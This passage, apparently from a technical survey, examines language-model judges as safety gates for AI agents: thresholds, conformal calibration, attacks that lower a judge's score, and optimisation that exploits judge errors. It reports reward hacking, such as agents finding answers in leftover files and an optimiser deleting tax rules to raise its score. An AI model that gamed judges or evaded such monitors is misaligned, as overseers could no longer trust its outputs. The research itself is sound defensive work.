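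Even the labels on the answers can affect a model's choice. Rafe and Das gave Jev yes-or-no questions in which a description explained what each answer meant, then swapped the words "yes" and "no" without changing the descriptions. A model that followed the descriptions would have kept choosing the same ones. On the workflow questions, Jev chose the other description in about half the cases. Its choices hardly changed when the labels were digits or random strings, so using such labels is an easy precaution for builders.

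A builder can test several wordings of a rule and keep the best, but nobody controls how the actions are worded. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) examined the effect of that wording using complaints from US bank customers. Two language models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, as if by writers who differed in age, location, education and social standing, with instructions to keep every fact. Jev and two general models then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

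The average differences between groups of writers were small, with every gap in payment rates below half a percentage point. Decisions on individual complaints were less consistent. GPT-4o-mini reached different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. With a fixed threshold on Jev's probability of a payment, the decisions differed 2.6% or 3.3% of the time, depending on which model had rewritten the complaints. Even these lower rates are not negligible, because payments were rare. If the system had paid 8.6% of versions at random, which was the payment rate in the 3.3% case, decisions on two versions would have differed only about 16% of the time.

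Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites and reported material changes to the facts in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. Leaving out the flagged rewrites lowered Jev's disagreement rate only from 3.3% to 3.0% on the complaints in the sample, though 40 complaints are too few to rule out a larger effect. Jev did respond to the facts, and its response to a change in the relevant ones was 75 times the largest gap between groups of writers.

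### What a fixed threshold does with a wrong score

One might hope that a strict cutoff in code would smooth out this variation. It can't, because the code receives only the score. Take two emails that report the same facts and get scores s and s′, with s the lower. The gate treats them differently whenever

s < θ ≤ s′

Suppose "The tenant in 4B is back in hospital" scores 0.81 for identity and "4B has been readmitted, so nobody's home" scores 0.47. With θ at 0.5, the personal-data rule blocks the first and allows the second. Lowering θ to 0.4 would block both, but some other pair would then fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In Priest's data, moving the threshold so that one percentage point more or fewer of the complaints were paid left the disagreement rate between 3.0% and 3.5%. Averaging Jev's probabilities over six orderings of the answers lowered the rate from 3.3% to 3.2%. The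 general model that returned a verdict with no score had a rate of 3.8%, which wasn't reliably worse than the threshold's.

If the judge gives 0.30 to a routine weekly message that reveals a tenant's illness, the gate will send that message every week. A human reviewer who missed the disclosure half the time would probably stop the message within a month. But a repeated error is easier to trace, as Fernandez found, and the builder can then add a counterexample to the rule and test the new wording on old cases.

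Jev's top answer changed in 2.5% of cases when Priest sent it the same complaint twice. A hosted model may also drift over time, as Beno's two-week comparison suggests for Celeris-1 and Span-02. Priest found no drift in Jev beyond the usual variation between repeated requests. Sharma and colleagues check for drift by sending the same 200 test items at the start of every session and comparing the answers with the last accepted run. A gate's operator could do the same each morning with emails whose correct outcome is already known.

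## Where should the threshold be set, and what can it guarantee?

The right threshold depends on the scores a judge gives, and it need not be 0.5. If a judge gives leaked diagnoses about 0.3 and repair messages about 0.05, the builder should put the threshold somewhere between those scores. Usually, though, the scores of violations and harmless emails overlap, so lowering the threshold to catch more violations also blocks more harmless emails.

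A builder could derive the threshold from how harmful each kind of error is, as Sharma and colleagues did for phishing emails, but that works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. Ray instead fixes the share of violations that the gate may miss and looks for the lowest false-block rate within that limit. The scores then don't have to be probabilities, as long as violations tend to score higher than harmless actions.

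### The best possible error curve

To check the theory, Ray simulated a judge whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless actions and one for violations, with peaks 2.5 standard deviations apart. This judge ranks a random violation above a random harmless action about 96% of the time, more often than any of the 23 real judges did on AgentDojo. Even so, each further reduction in misses sharply increases the share of harmless actions it flags. The figures below are calculated from the two curves.

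| Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.25% | 62% |

These are four points on the judge's ROC curve, which gives the lowest false-block rate for each miss rate. Ray's Theorem 2 says that no gate can do better:

B\*(β) = roc_I(β)

Here, I is all the information the gate can consult before the action happens, β is the highest miss rate the builder will accept, and B\* is the lowest false-block rate any rule can reach. The result rests on a lemma that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933. Each possible score has a ratio, which is how often violations receive it divided by how often harmless actions do. The best rule blocks the scores with the highest ratios first and continues until the miss rate has fallen to β, tossing a weighted coin for the last score if necessary.

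If higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, a single threshold is the best rule. But if a judge tends to return exactly 0 for violations it can't read, code that blocks at 0 as well as above 0.5 might beat any single threshold.

Code can get the most out of a score in this way, but it adds no information about what the text means. If the judge gives 0.30 both to a leaked diagnosis and to a note about a dripping tap, no arithmetic on 0.30 will separate them. New information, such as a second judge's score or a record of whether the tenant agreed to share the news, might separate them. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, but it can make a particular judge worse if that judge handles longer prompts badly. When Ray averaged the scores of three judges, the area under the curve was 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge, a difference that could be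 due to chance.

Builders can also use the curve to specify what they need from a judge. Ray's example is a false-block rate of at most 10% at a miss rate of 5%. The simulated judge would fail this requirement, because it blocks 20% of harmless actions at that miss rate.

### Small miss rates add up

An agent may take dozens of actions on one task, and a single leaked diagnosis is enough to break the rule. Call a run of H actions an episode. If a fraction q of the proposed actions are violations, the gate misses a fraction b of those, and each action is independent of the others, the probability that at least one violation gets through is

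R = 1 − (1 − qb)^H

If a judge's miss rate is 2% and one action in a hundred is a violation, the risk of missing at least one violation over 100 actions is 1 − 0.9998^100, or about 2%. If every action is a violation, the risk is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An agent that an attacker controls may propose almost nothing but violations, so a builder can't rely on violations being rare when it matters most. To keep the risk at 5% over 100 actions, the miss rate can be as high as 5% if one action in a hundred is a violation, but only 0.05% if all of them are.

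Independence is a strong assumption, since a judge that misreads an email once will probably misread it again. Suppose the agent proposes the same violating email 100 times and the judge always gives it the same score. Then there is a 2% chance that all 100 copies leak, and otherwise none do. The expected number of leaks is still two, the same as if the judge's errors were independent.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled violations

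Conformal calibration is a way to pick a threshold from labelled examples so that the miss rate stays below a target on average, whatever shape the distribution of scores has. Ray's Theorem 4 applies it to whole episodes. The procedure is short:

1. Choose δ, the highest acceptable probability that an episode contains a missed violation, and H, the number of actions in an episode.
2. Divide δ by H to get a target miss rate for each action.
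3. Collect n labelled violations and have the judge score them.
4. Compute k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down.
5. Use the k-th lowest of the n scores as the threshold. If k is 0, block everything.

Suppose the next violation comes from the same source as the labelled ones, so that its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The gate misses it only if its score is below the k-th lowest labelled score, which puts it among the k lowest of all. This happens with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H. The probability of at least one miss in H actions is at most the sum of the H separate probabilities, and therefore at most δ. This last step doesn't require independence, and it holds even if every action in the episode is a violation.

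For a 5% risk over 20 steps, the target is 0.05/20, or 0.25% per action. For k to reach 1, (n + 1) × 0.0025 must be at least 1, so the builder needs at least 399 labelled violations. With 398, the method has to block every action. If only one email in a thousand breaks the rule, finding 399 violations means labelling about 400,000 emails, unless the builder can find violations another way or write them. Written examples may not resemble real violations, which would undermine the guarantee.

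With exactly 399 violations, the lowest-scoring one sets the threshold. If someone has mislabelled a harmless email as a violation and the judge scored it at 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.01 and the gate stops nearly all mail. Collecting 799 violations would help, because the second-lowest score would then set the threshold.

The guaranteed miss rate of 0.25% is also only an average over all the sets of violations that the builder might have collected, and a real builder has only one set. The true miss rate exceeds 0.75% whenever all 399 labelled violations score above the lowest-scoring 0.75% of violations, which has a probability of 0.9925^399, or about 5%. So about one in twenty builders who follow the procedure correctly will have more than three times the target miss rate without knowing it. Like an overall accuracy figure, the guarantee can also hide a rare kind of violation that the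 judge always misses. It doesn't limit false blocks, and it no longer holds if an attacker rewrites violations so that they score lower.

### Calibration with too few violations

Ray tried the procedure on the 132 AgentDojo instructions, treating each as a single action, and repeatedly split the 35 violations into halves, one to set the threshold and one to test it. At the 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything. This would happen with any judge, because a 5% target for a single action requires 19 labelled violations and half of 35 is at most 18.

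When the target miss rate was 10%, a single low-scoring violation set the threshold. Google's Gemma-2-9B then missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. At a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the upper limit of that estimate was 26.4%, so the test can't show that it met the target. Across 23 judges and four targets, the gate blocked everything in 24 of the 92 results. In another 42, the estimated miss rate met the target but its upper limit did not.

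Calibration blocks far fewer harmless calls when the judge's scores separate them well from violations. On a set of 60 tool calls that Ray compiled, a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked violations above harmless calls 98% of the time. At the 10% target, it missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless calls. That set is small, and its violations were probably easier to recognise.

The builder can avoid dividing by H by labelling complete episodes, recording the lowest score given to any violation in each, and calibrating on those scores. By the same arithmetic, a 5% target then needs only 19 episodes. But someone has to label every action in those episodes, and future episodes must resemble them as wholes, including in how the agent reacts to being blocked.

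*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) assigns each field of a tool call a role and gives each role its own threshold and risk budget. For the email assistant, the recipient and the body might have separate budgets, so that a good record on recipients couldn't hide misses in the body. Each role needs its own labelled violations, and roles with too few to set their own threshold share one. Fields from the same episode may be similar, in which case 399 fields from 40 episodes provide less evidence than 399 from separate episodes. The paper describes a more cautious version that counts only one field per episode, but its main results don't use it.

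### What the agent does after a block

All of this assumes that blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes. But a blocked agent may give up, reword the email or try another tool, and the labelled examples usually come from an agent that ran without blocking.

Ray's Proposition 2 shows how much this can matter, using two imaginary agents that each propose two emails. The judge gives every email the same score, so its scores can't identify violations. The first email is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, both agents follow it with a harmless one. If the gate blocks it, agent A's next email is still harmless, but agent B's is a violation with probability p.

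Without a gate, the two agents behave identically, and the judge has the same error rates on both. But to rule out violations, the gate must block the first email from either agent and also the second email from B. The expected number of harmless emails blocked is 1 − q for A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B, or 0.8 and 1.3 if q is 0.2 and p is 0.5. A builder can't tell which of the two agents they have from logs of ungated runs, however many they collect.

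If the builder can specify how the agent responds to blocks, Theorem 3 gives the best policy for a finite model. At each step, the gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

where p is now the probability that the proposed action is a violation given everything seen so far, λ is the cost of letting a violation through, and w is the cost of blocking a harmless action. Γ is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the action. When blocking changes nothing later on, Γ is zero and the rule becomes a fixed threshold, p ≥ w/(λ + w). With a miss 20 times as costly as a false block, this is the 1/21 from the phishing example. If a block tends to provoke further attempts, Γ is positive and the threshold should be higher.

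Ray used a small invented model to calculate how much it helps for a gate to keep a record of earlier scores. In the model, a blocked agent tries once more, and its second proposal gets the same score whatever the first one scored. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first scored high, and 2% of the time if the first scored low. To keep the risk at 5%, a gate with a record of the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

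### The gate in live runs

Ray also ran an actual agent through AgentDojo with a gate in place. The agent used a 7-billion-parameter model, and each arrangement ran for 949 episodes.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | .254 |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | .243 |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | .180 |

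The fall from 45 attacks to 4 is far too large to be due to chance. The lighter gate had no clear effect, since a fall from 45 to 30 could plausibly be due to chance after accounting for differences between types of task.

It is hard to say how much of the heavier gate's success came from the judge. A gate that blocks 78% of calls will stop many attacks even if its scores are meaningless, and comparing it with one that blocks 78% of calls at random would help show how much the judge contributed. There are reasons to doubt that it contributed much. On the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the heavier gate blocked 85% of calls and task success fell from .264 to .163. The gate also used the smaller judge, and a model of that size did little better than chance in the separate test of whether judges notice who gave an instruction.

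Gemma-2-9B's respectable score on static examples also did not carry over to live runs. It had an area under the curve of 0.813 on the AgentDojo instructions, but none of the three thresholds tried with it clearly reduced successful attacks in live banking and workplace chat tasks. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls, and successful attacks fell from 12 to 9 out of 144.

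Ray reran 389 episodes, comparing the same task and attack with and without the heavier gate, to see whether blocking changed what the agent went on to do. In 34 cases the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with the gate. Ray attributes those five to the gate diverting the agent, but they might be ordinary variation. Between the original run and the rerun, the number of successful attacks on the same tasks fell from 45 to 38 without a gate and rose from 4 to 9 with the heavier gate. The proof of Proposition 2 doesn't depend on these five cases, but they are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

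### Bounding harm when nobody knows the true theory

AI alignment researchers have studied the same division of labour for much more capable systems. A predictor estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and a fixed rule rejects the action if the estimate is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask when such an estimate can serve as an upper bound on the true probability.

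Their predictor is Bayesian. It starts with a list of theories about the world, gives each a prior weight, and adjusts the weights as data comes in. Suppose two theories remain about a payment to a new supplier. On one, which has a weight of 0.9, the supplier is genuine and the payment has a 1% chance of causing harm. On the other, with a weight of 0.1, the supplier is a fraud and the chance is 60%. The weighted average is

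0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069

so a gate with a limit of 10% would let the payment through. If the supplier is in fact a fraud, the real risk is 60%.

Bengio and colleagues replace the average with the estimate from a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. Here the products are 0.009 and 0.06, so the gate uses the fraud theory's 60% and rejects the payment. They prove that if the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the cautious theory's probability of harm will eventually always be at least as high as the true theory's. The true theory's weight approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, so eventually another theory can have a larger product only if it assigns harm a higher probability. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

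An agent's observations aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it did before. For that case, the gate keeps every theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier ones, and takes the highest probability of harm among them:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory), over the theories kept

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight. If that prior weight is one in a million and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.00000005. With α that small, the gate keeps some extremely unlikely theories, and a single alarming one is enough to block an action.

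Both results assume that the true theory is on the list with a weight above zero, and that the predictor computes the weights exactly. A neural network would only approximate them, and correcting for its errors is one of the paper's open problems.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simple game. A machine has ten levers, each with ten known yes-or-no features. The agent has to learn by playing which features affect a lever's average reward. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent prefers high rewards, which makes it more likely to choose the dangerous levers. The researchers tested each guardrail in 10,000 games of at most 25 turns.

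With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. This happened even when the limit on acceptable risk was fairly high, because the highest risk estimate among the theories still under consideration was usually too high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain weighted average.

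The guarantee probably covers only the over-cautious end of that range. The game has 1,024 possible theories with equal prior weights, so a δ of 5% requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The theorem gives no guarantee for any α above 1/1,024.

The threshold needs to be set with the whole episode in mind, even when the guardrail's scores are perfect. Another guardrail in the test knew the true theory and so made no prediction errors, but with a limit of 10% per action, its agent still died often. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%.

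In the game, harm is an explosion. Outside the game, Bengio and colleagues leave it to others to supply a process that produces data about harm. They point out that, with any such process, the theories "this causes harm" and "this causes harm to be recorded" fit the data equally well until the recording first fails. A small α keeps both theories under consideration. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the gate may be able to reject the first action that would tamper with them.

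### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, build a research plan around such a predictor. Their Scientist AI would generate theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own and no memory from one question to the next. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. It would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold.

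One interpretation of "personal data" might count a flat number in the plumber's email as identifying someone, and another might not. The gate would block the email if it was likely to break the rule under either interpretation. As with a gate that blocks when any judge flags, adding interpretations can only increase the number of blocks.

People write the safety rule in this scheme, and the predictor supplies its possible meanings, so the predictor partly determines what counts as harm. The plan assumes that the predictor has no goals and requires it to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, since a more capable agent might find a way around it. Builders who choose a small judge because it is fast and cheap work against this requirement. The paper reports no experiments with the guardrail. For the near term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models, which they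 admit are not perfectly reliable.

### A theorem about an honest predictor

Training might still produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unlikely under certain conditions. The training data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say rather than imitate them. Training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world.

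The gate around the predictor compares releasing a prediction with withholding it. It withholds when

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

where Q is the predictor's probability, H is the harmful event, α is now the gate's threshold, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). An increase in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 on this scale, and so does an increase from 50% to 67%. The rule is therefore much stricter about rare harms than a limit on the added probability would be.

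A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the gate would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every prediction. The main theorem is

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, but the bound is useful only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

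They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. A predictor that misunderstands one manipulative technique might misjudge every turn that uses it, just as two similar judges may miss the same emails. They argue that C is small because training that ignores consequences doesn't select for dangerous predictors. That is plausible, but they don't measure it.

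The theorem wouldn't help much with the email assistant. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but one ordinary miss is enough to reveal a tenant's illness. It doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries, or honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. It also assumes that withholding an action is the safe default, which is false when the action is a rent payment.

The designers choose which event counts as harmful, which Bengio and colleagues call a "very difficult normative question" and don't try to answer. They also need a separate assumption about the ideal predictor, because many releases that are each acceptable might together add too much risk. When the number of releases is limited, they suggest dividing the total risk allowance among the releases, much as Ray's calibration divides δ by H.

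## How can the scores be corrupted?

Ray's calibrated threshold limits misses only while new violations get scores similar to those of the labelled ones. Errors, drift and interference can all break that match. Some interference is deliberate, and some is a side effect of how people tune these systems. The score, or the threshold the gate compares it with, can go wrong in five places.

| Where it goes wrong | What happens | Effect on the email to the plumber |
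|---|---|---|
| Text the judge reads | The agent, or someone influencing it, changes what the judge sees | The judge gives 0.3 for health instead of 0.93 |
| Optimisation against the score | A builder keeps whichever assistant gets the fewest blocks | The assistant comes to write emails that the judge misreads |
| Software between judge and gate | A reply is unreadable and code fills in a default | The gate acts on a score the judge never gave |
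| Calibration labels | People mark hard violations as harmless | The threshold ends up too high |
| Rules and thresholds | Someone rewords a question or raises a threshold | An accurate score no longer triggers a block |

### Interference with what the judge reads

Ray's Theorem 5 bounds the damage an attacker can do by changing what the judge sees. It assumes the attacker knows how the judge scores and where the threshold is, and can change the judge's input at every step by up to a fixed amount. The action itself stays the same, and it still breaks the rule.

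Let e be the largest increase in the miss rate that this attacker can cause at any threshold. Suppose the builder has calibrated the gate on ordinary violations, so that an episode of H actions contains a missed violation with probability at most d. Under attack, the limit becomes

P(at least one miss in the episode) ≤ min(1, d + He)

The proof adds one step to the proof of the original guarantee. Calibration keeps the average miss rate for each action at or below d/H, and interference can raise it to d/H + e. Adding this up over H actions gives d + He. With d = 0.05, H = 20 and e = 0.01, an attacker who makes the judge miss one more violation in a hundred raises the bound fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25. The actual risk can come close to this bound. If all 20 actions are violations and the misses are independent, the risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0125)^20, or about 22%.

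A builder can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, d/H − e. This works only if the builder knows that e is below d/H, which is 0.0025 here. If e were 0.001, the target would be 0.0015. The procedure would then need at least 666 labelled violations instead of 399, and Ray's simulated judge would block about 68% of harmless actions instead of 62%.

Ray measured far larger effects. Ray kept the threshold at 0.5 and made one small change, chosen in advance, to what 11 judges saw of the 35 AgentDojo violations. For eight of the judges, the share of violations missed rose by between 0.20 and 0.60. Gemma-2-9B's share, for example, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Even a rise of 0.20 is 80 times the largest e that recalibration could absorb in the example above.

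The results for the other three judges were inconclusive, and two of them, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer violations than before. But a judge that resists one alteration may not resist others. In a secondary test, Ray tried several alterations and kept the most effective, and Claude Opus 4.5's miss rate rose by 0.28 on 25 violations that it normally flagged.

Ray tested only one threshold, so these figures don't show that every calibrated gate would fail. But recalibration requires an upper limit on the damage any attacker could do, and an experiment like this shows only that an attacker can do at least a certain amount. Nobody has measured that upper limit for a real judge. Builders can instead limit what the judge reads, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

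Even harmless added text can change a judge's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding a single harmless, irrelevant document changed some verdicts in tests of five guardrails built on language models. Builders can't avoid this problem by withholding the whole conversation, because a judge needs to see some of it to tell whether the user authorised a transfer.

### Why search finds a judge's mistakes

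Scores can also go wrong when nobody is attacking. Suppose a builder tries several prompts for the assistant and keeps the one whose emails the judge blocks least often. Those emails may be blocked less often because they disclose less, or because they disclose just as much in words that the judge misreads, and the builder can't tell which from the block rate alone.

When a judge only measures a system, its rare errors make little difference to the average. Choosing by score gives those errors much more influence. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an invented system with five possible outputs. One of them appears only 0.5% of the time and has a true quality of 0.10, but the evaluator gives it 1.00, its highest score. The error adds less than 0.005 to the system's average score. If the system instead generates n candidates and returns the one with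 the highest score, the probability of getting the bad output is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

which is 39% for 100 candidates and over 99% for 1,000. The true quality of the chosen output first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, because selection weeds out the poor outputs that the evaluator scores correctly. It then falls towards 0.10. Someone who stopped after a few candidates would conclude that the evaluator worked well.

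Some scoring errors do no harm in selection. For example, an evaluator that adds 0.2 to every score still ranks the outputs correctly. Selection can do harm when the search can reach outputs that the judge overrates relative to others. Wahi shows that staying close to the original system doesn't prevent this if that system already produces the overrated output often.

The same thing happens with real models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school maths problems, using its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The model never saw the correct answers when judging. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from the reward rather than the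 training method.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length, which left many wrong answers to make more convincing. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and when the model was allowed to reason, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The gap can also widen without training. On programming problems, picking the program the judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap between approval and test results from 20 points to 59.

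A blocked agent that rewords its email and tries again is running a similar search, one candidate at a time. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a gate that explains each refusal and lets the agent retry up to a set limit. After that, the gate blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who gets the full history. Explaining a refusal is safe when the rule is a spending cap, because rewording a request doesn't change the amount. When the rule depends on a judge, the agent also learns something from each explanation about what the judge accepts, so the limit on retries matters more.

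### Better judges, panels and answering first

Using a more accurate judge helps up to a point. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on maths problems against fixed judges, in 12 pairings of model and judge. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any pairing. The most accurate judge accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at first and about half by the end. The other judges were accepting 76% to 99% of wrong answers by the end. Accepting a wrong answer is equivalent to a miss at a gate, so even the best of these judges would have become a poor gate.

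The judge wasn't responsible for all of the missing progress. The smaller model made no clear gain even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers.

Optimisation also makes panels of judges less reliable. Zhou required all three judges, each from a different model family, to accept an answer. After the model was trained against a single judge, this panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou trained the model against the panel itself, the figure rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers.

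Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility rises, and the judges have nothing else in common, then

P(all accept | wrong) ≥ P₁ × P₂ × P₃

where each P is one judge's own rate of accepting wrong answers. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, which moves them to where all three judges say yes. A panel therefore protects against mistakes peculiar to one judge, and a builder can't assume that those are the mistakes a search will find.

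A much more effective remedy in Zhou's tests was to make the judge write down its own answer before considering the candidate, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer with the candidate already in front of it.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the idea on short programs. One model wrote candidates in batches, and the two highest-scoring ones became the starting point for the next batch. Half of the score came from tests visible to the search and half from a ready-made judge running on Claude Opus 4.8. On a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 candidates in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge had cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to commit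 to its own solution first, the number of such candidates fell to zero in both runs.

On a task about reading durations, the judge's own solution was wrong, and committing to it first raised the number of highly rated failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Gozel suggests a quick test before relying on this remedy, in which the judge solves the tasks itself and its answers are checked. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. As the ordinary judge, Haiku let through only 4 bad candidates out of 96. These results come from four small tasks, two of which gave the search nothing to exploit.

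For a gate, the remedy suits questions with a definite answer. In Eisele's refund example, a judge could read only the user's request and state the amount, and code could compare that with the proposed refund. The remedy doesn't suit a question like "does this email contain personal data?", because the judge has nothing to work out before reading the email.

### When software supplies the number

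An accurate judge doesn't help if the gate receives a different score from the one the judge gave. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such a case from an early prototype. A judge rated code quality from 1 to 5, and a second model, the optimiser, kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human reviewers. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no ratings. The parser, the code that extracts the ratings, ran into errors and silently filled in a 3 for everything.

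The human ratings averaged closer to 3 than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s did, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection step promoted the gutted rubric as the best candidate, and only a human audit caught the problem. Each component worked as designed, but nobody had thought of the parser's default as part of the measurement.

Gates also need a default for missing scores, and the effect of that default depends on the threshold. In Ray's experiments, an unreadable reply from a judge counted as 0.5. A gate would block an action with that score if its threshold were 0.5 but allow it if the threshold were 0.7.

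Routine updates can also change a judge without anyone at the company deciding to change it. Gozel compared two releases of DeepEval, the package that supplied the ready-made judge, and found that three prompts were worded differently in the newer one. The changes didn't affect Gozel's conclusions, but a builder who installs such an update may be applying a threshold calibrated on the old judge to scores from a slightly different one.

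### Wrong labels and edited rules

Ray's procedure sets the threshold from the labelled violations with the lowest scores. The judge does worst on these, and people may well find them hard to recognise too. Suppose a builder has 799 labelled violations and a target miss rate of 0.25% per action, which puts the threshold at the second-lowest score. If the labellers had wrongly marked the eight lowest-scoring violations as harmless, 791 would remain and the lowest of those would set the threshold. That is the ninth-lowest of the original 799, so mislabelling 1% of the violations would raise the expected miss rate from 0.25% to 9/800, or about 1.1%.

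Corrections for bad labels exist, but each needs information that builders may not have. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that random label errors can push a related guarantee either above or below its target. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) derives the right threshold from noisy labels, but only if the error rate is known and the errors are random rather than concentrated on the hardest cases. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) offers a more cautious guarantee that holds even if an attacker has altered some of the calibration examples, provided the builder can put an upper limit on how many were altered.

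A wrong label can do lasting damage when an optimiser acts on it. In one of Wahi's systems, an agent reviewed contracts, and the software that imported human reviewers' decisions recorded some clauses as compliant even though the reviewers had written that they weren't. When the agent correctly reported that an agreement lacked required tax clauses, the evaluation marked this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but left it unable to check for those clauses properly.

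Edits to the rules are harder to classify as corruption, because most of them are legitimate. For instance, a manager who gets complaints about false blocks may raise a threshold and so let some real violations through. People may also test an edit on too few cases. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions until the judge agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of a 15-item subset, but it did so on only 51.9% of the full 54 items. Even if the size of each edit is limited, many small edits can add up to a large one.

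### A field report on demoting the judge

Wahi responded to these failures with PROCTOR, a system that automatically improves agents' prompts. It divides the work among four roles. A Critic diagnoses why the agent failed some test cases, an Optimizer drafts an edit to the prompt, and a Teacher grades the draft. All three are language models without tools, and they start each round with no memory of earlier rounds. Only the fourth, the Orchestrator, can run tests or change the prompt.

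An edit p to the current prompt S takes effect only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

where M is the result of the mechanical checks and T is the Teacher's verdict. The Orchestrator then reruns the training cases and keeps the edit only if the pass rate R has not fallen:

R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

A mechanical rejection always overrides the Teacher's approval. Here, the code's veto applies to changes in a system instead of actions by an agent.

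Wahi developed these rules while running such loops for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. Wahi counts eleven evaluation failures in four classes, although the paper's catalogue has twelve entries.

| Class | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Generous ratings for tidy code with serious faults; more weight on a stray semicolon than on an illegal 36-month term; rejection of correct explanations that lacked a stock phrase; scores given first and justified afterwards |
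| Test software and metrics | The silent default rating; a crash that gave correct answers zero; a word-overlap test that failed correct but shorter quotations |
| Reference labels | Reversed labels; a test case whose official answer no honest analysis would produce |
| Reward hacking | Agents that found the answers in leftover files; explanations fitted to one judge's taste; a judge tuned to a small subset |

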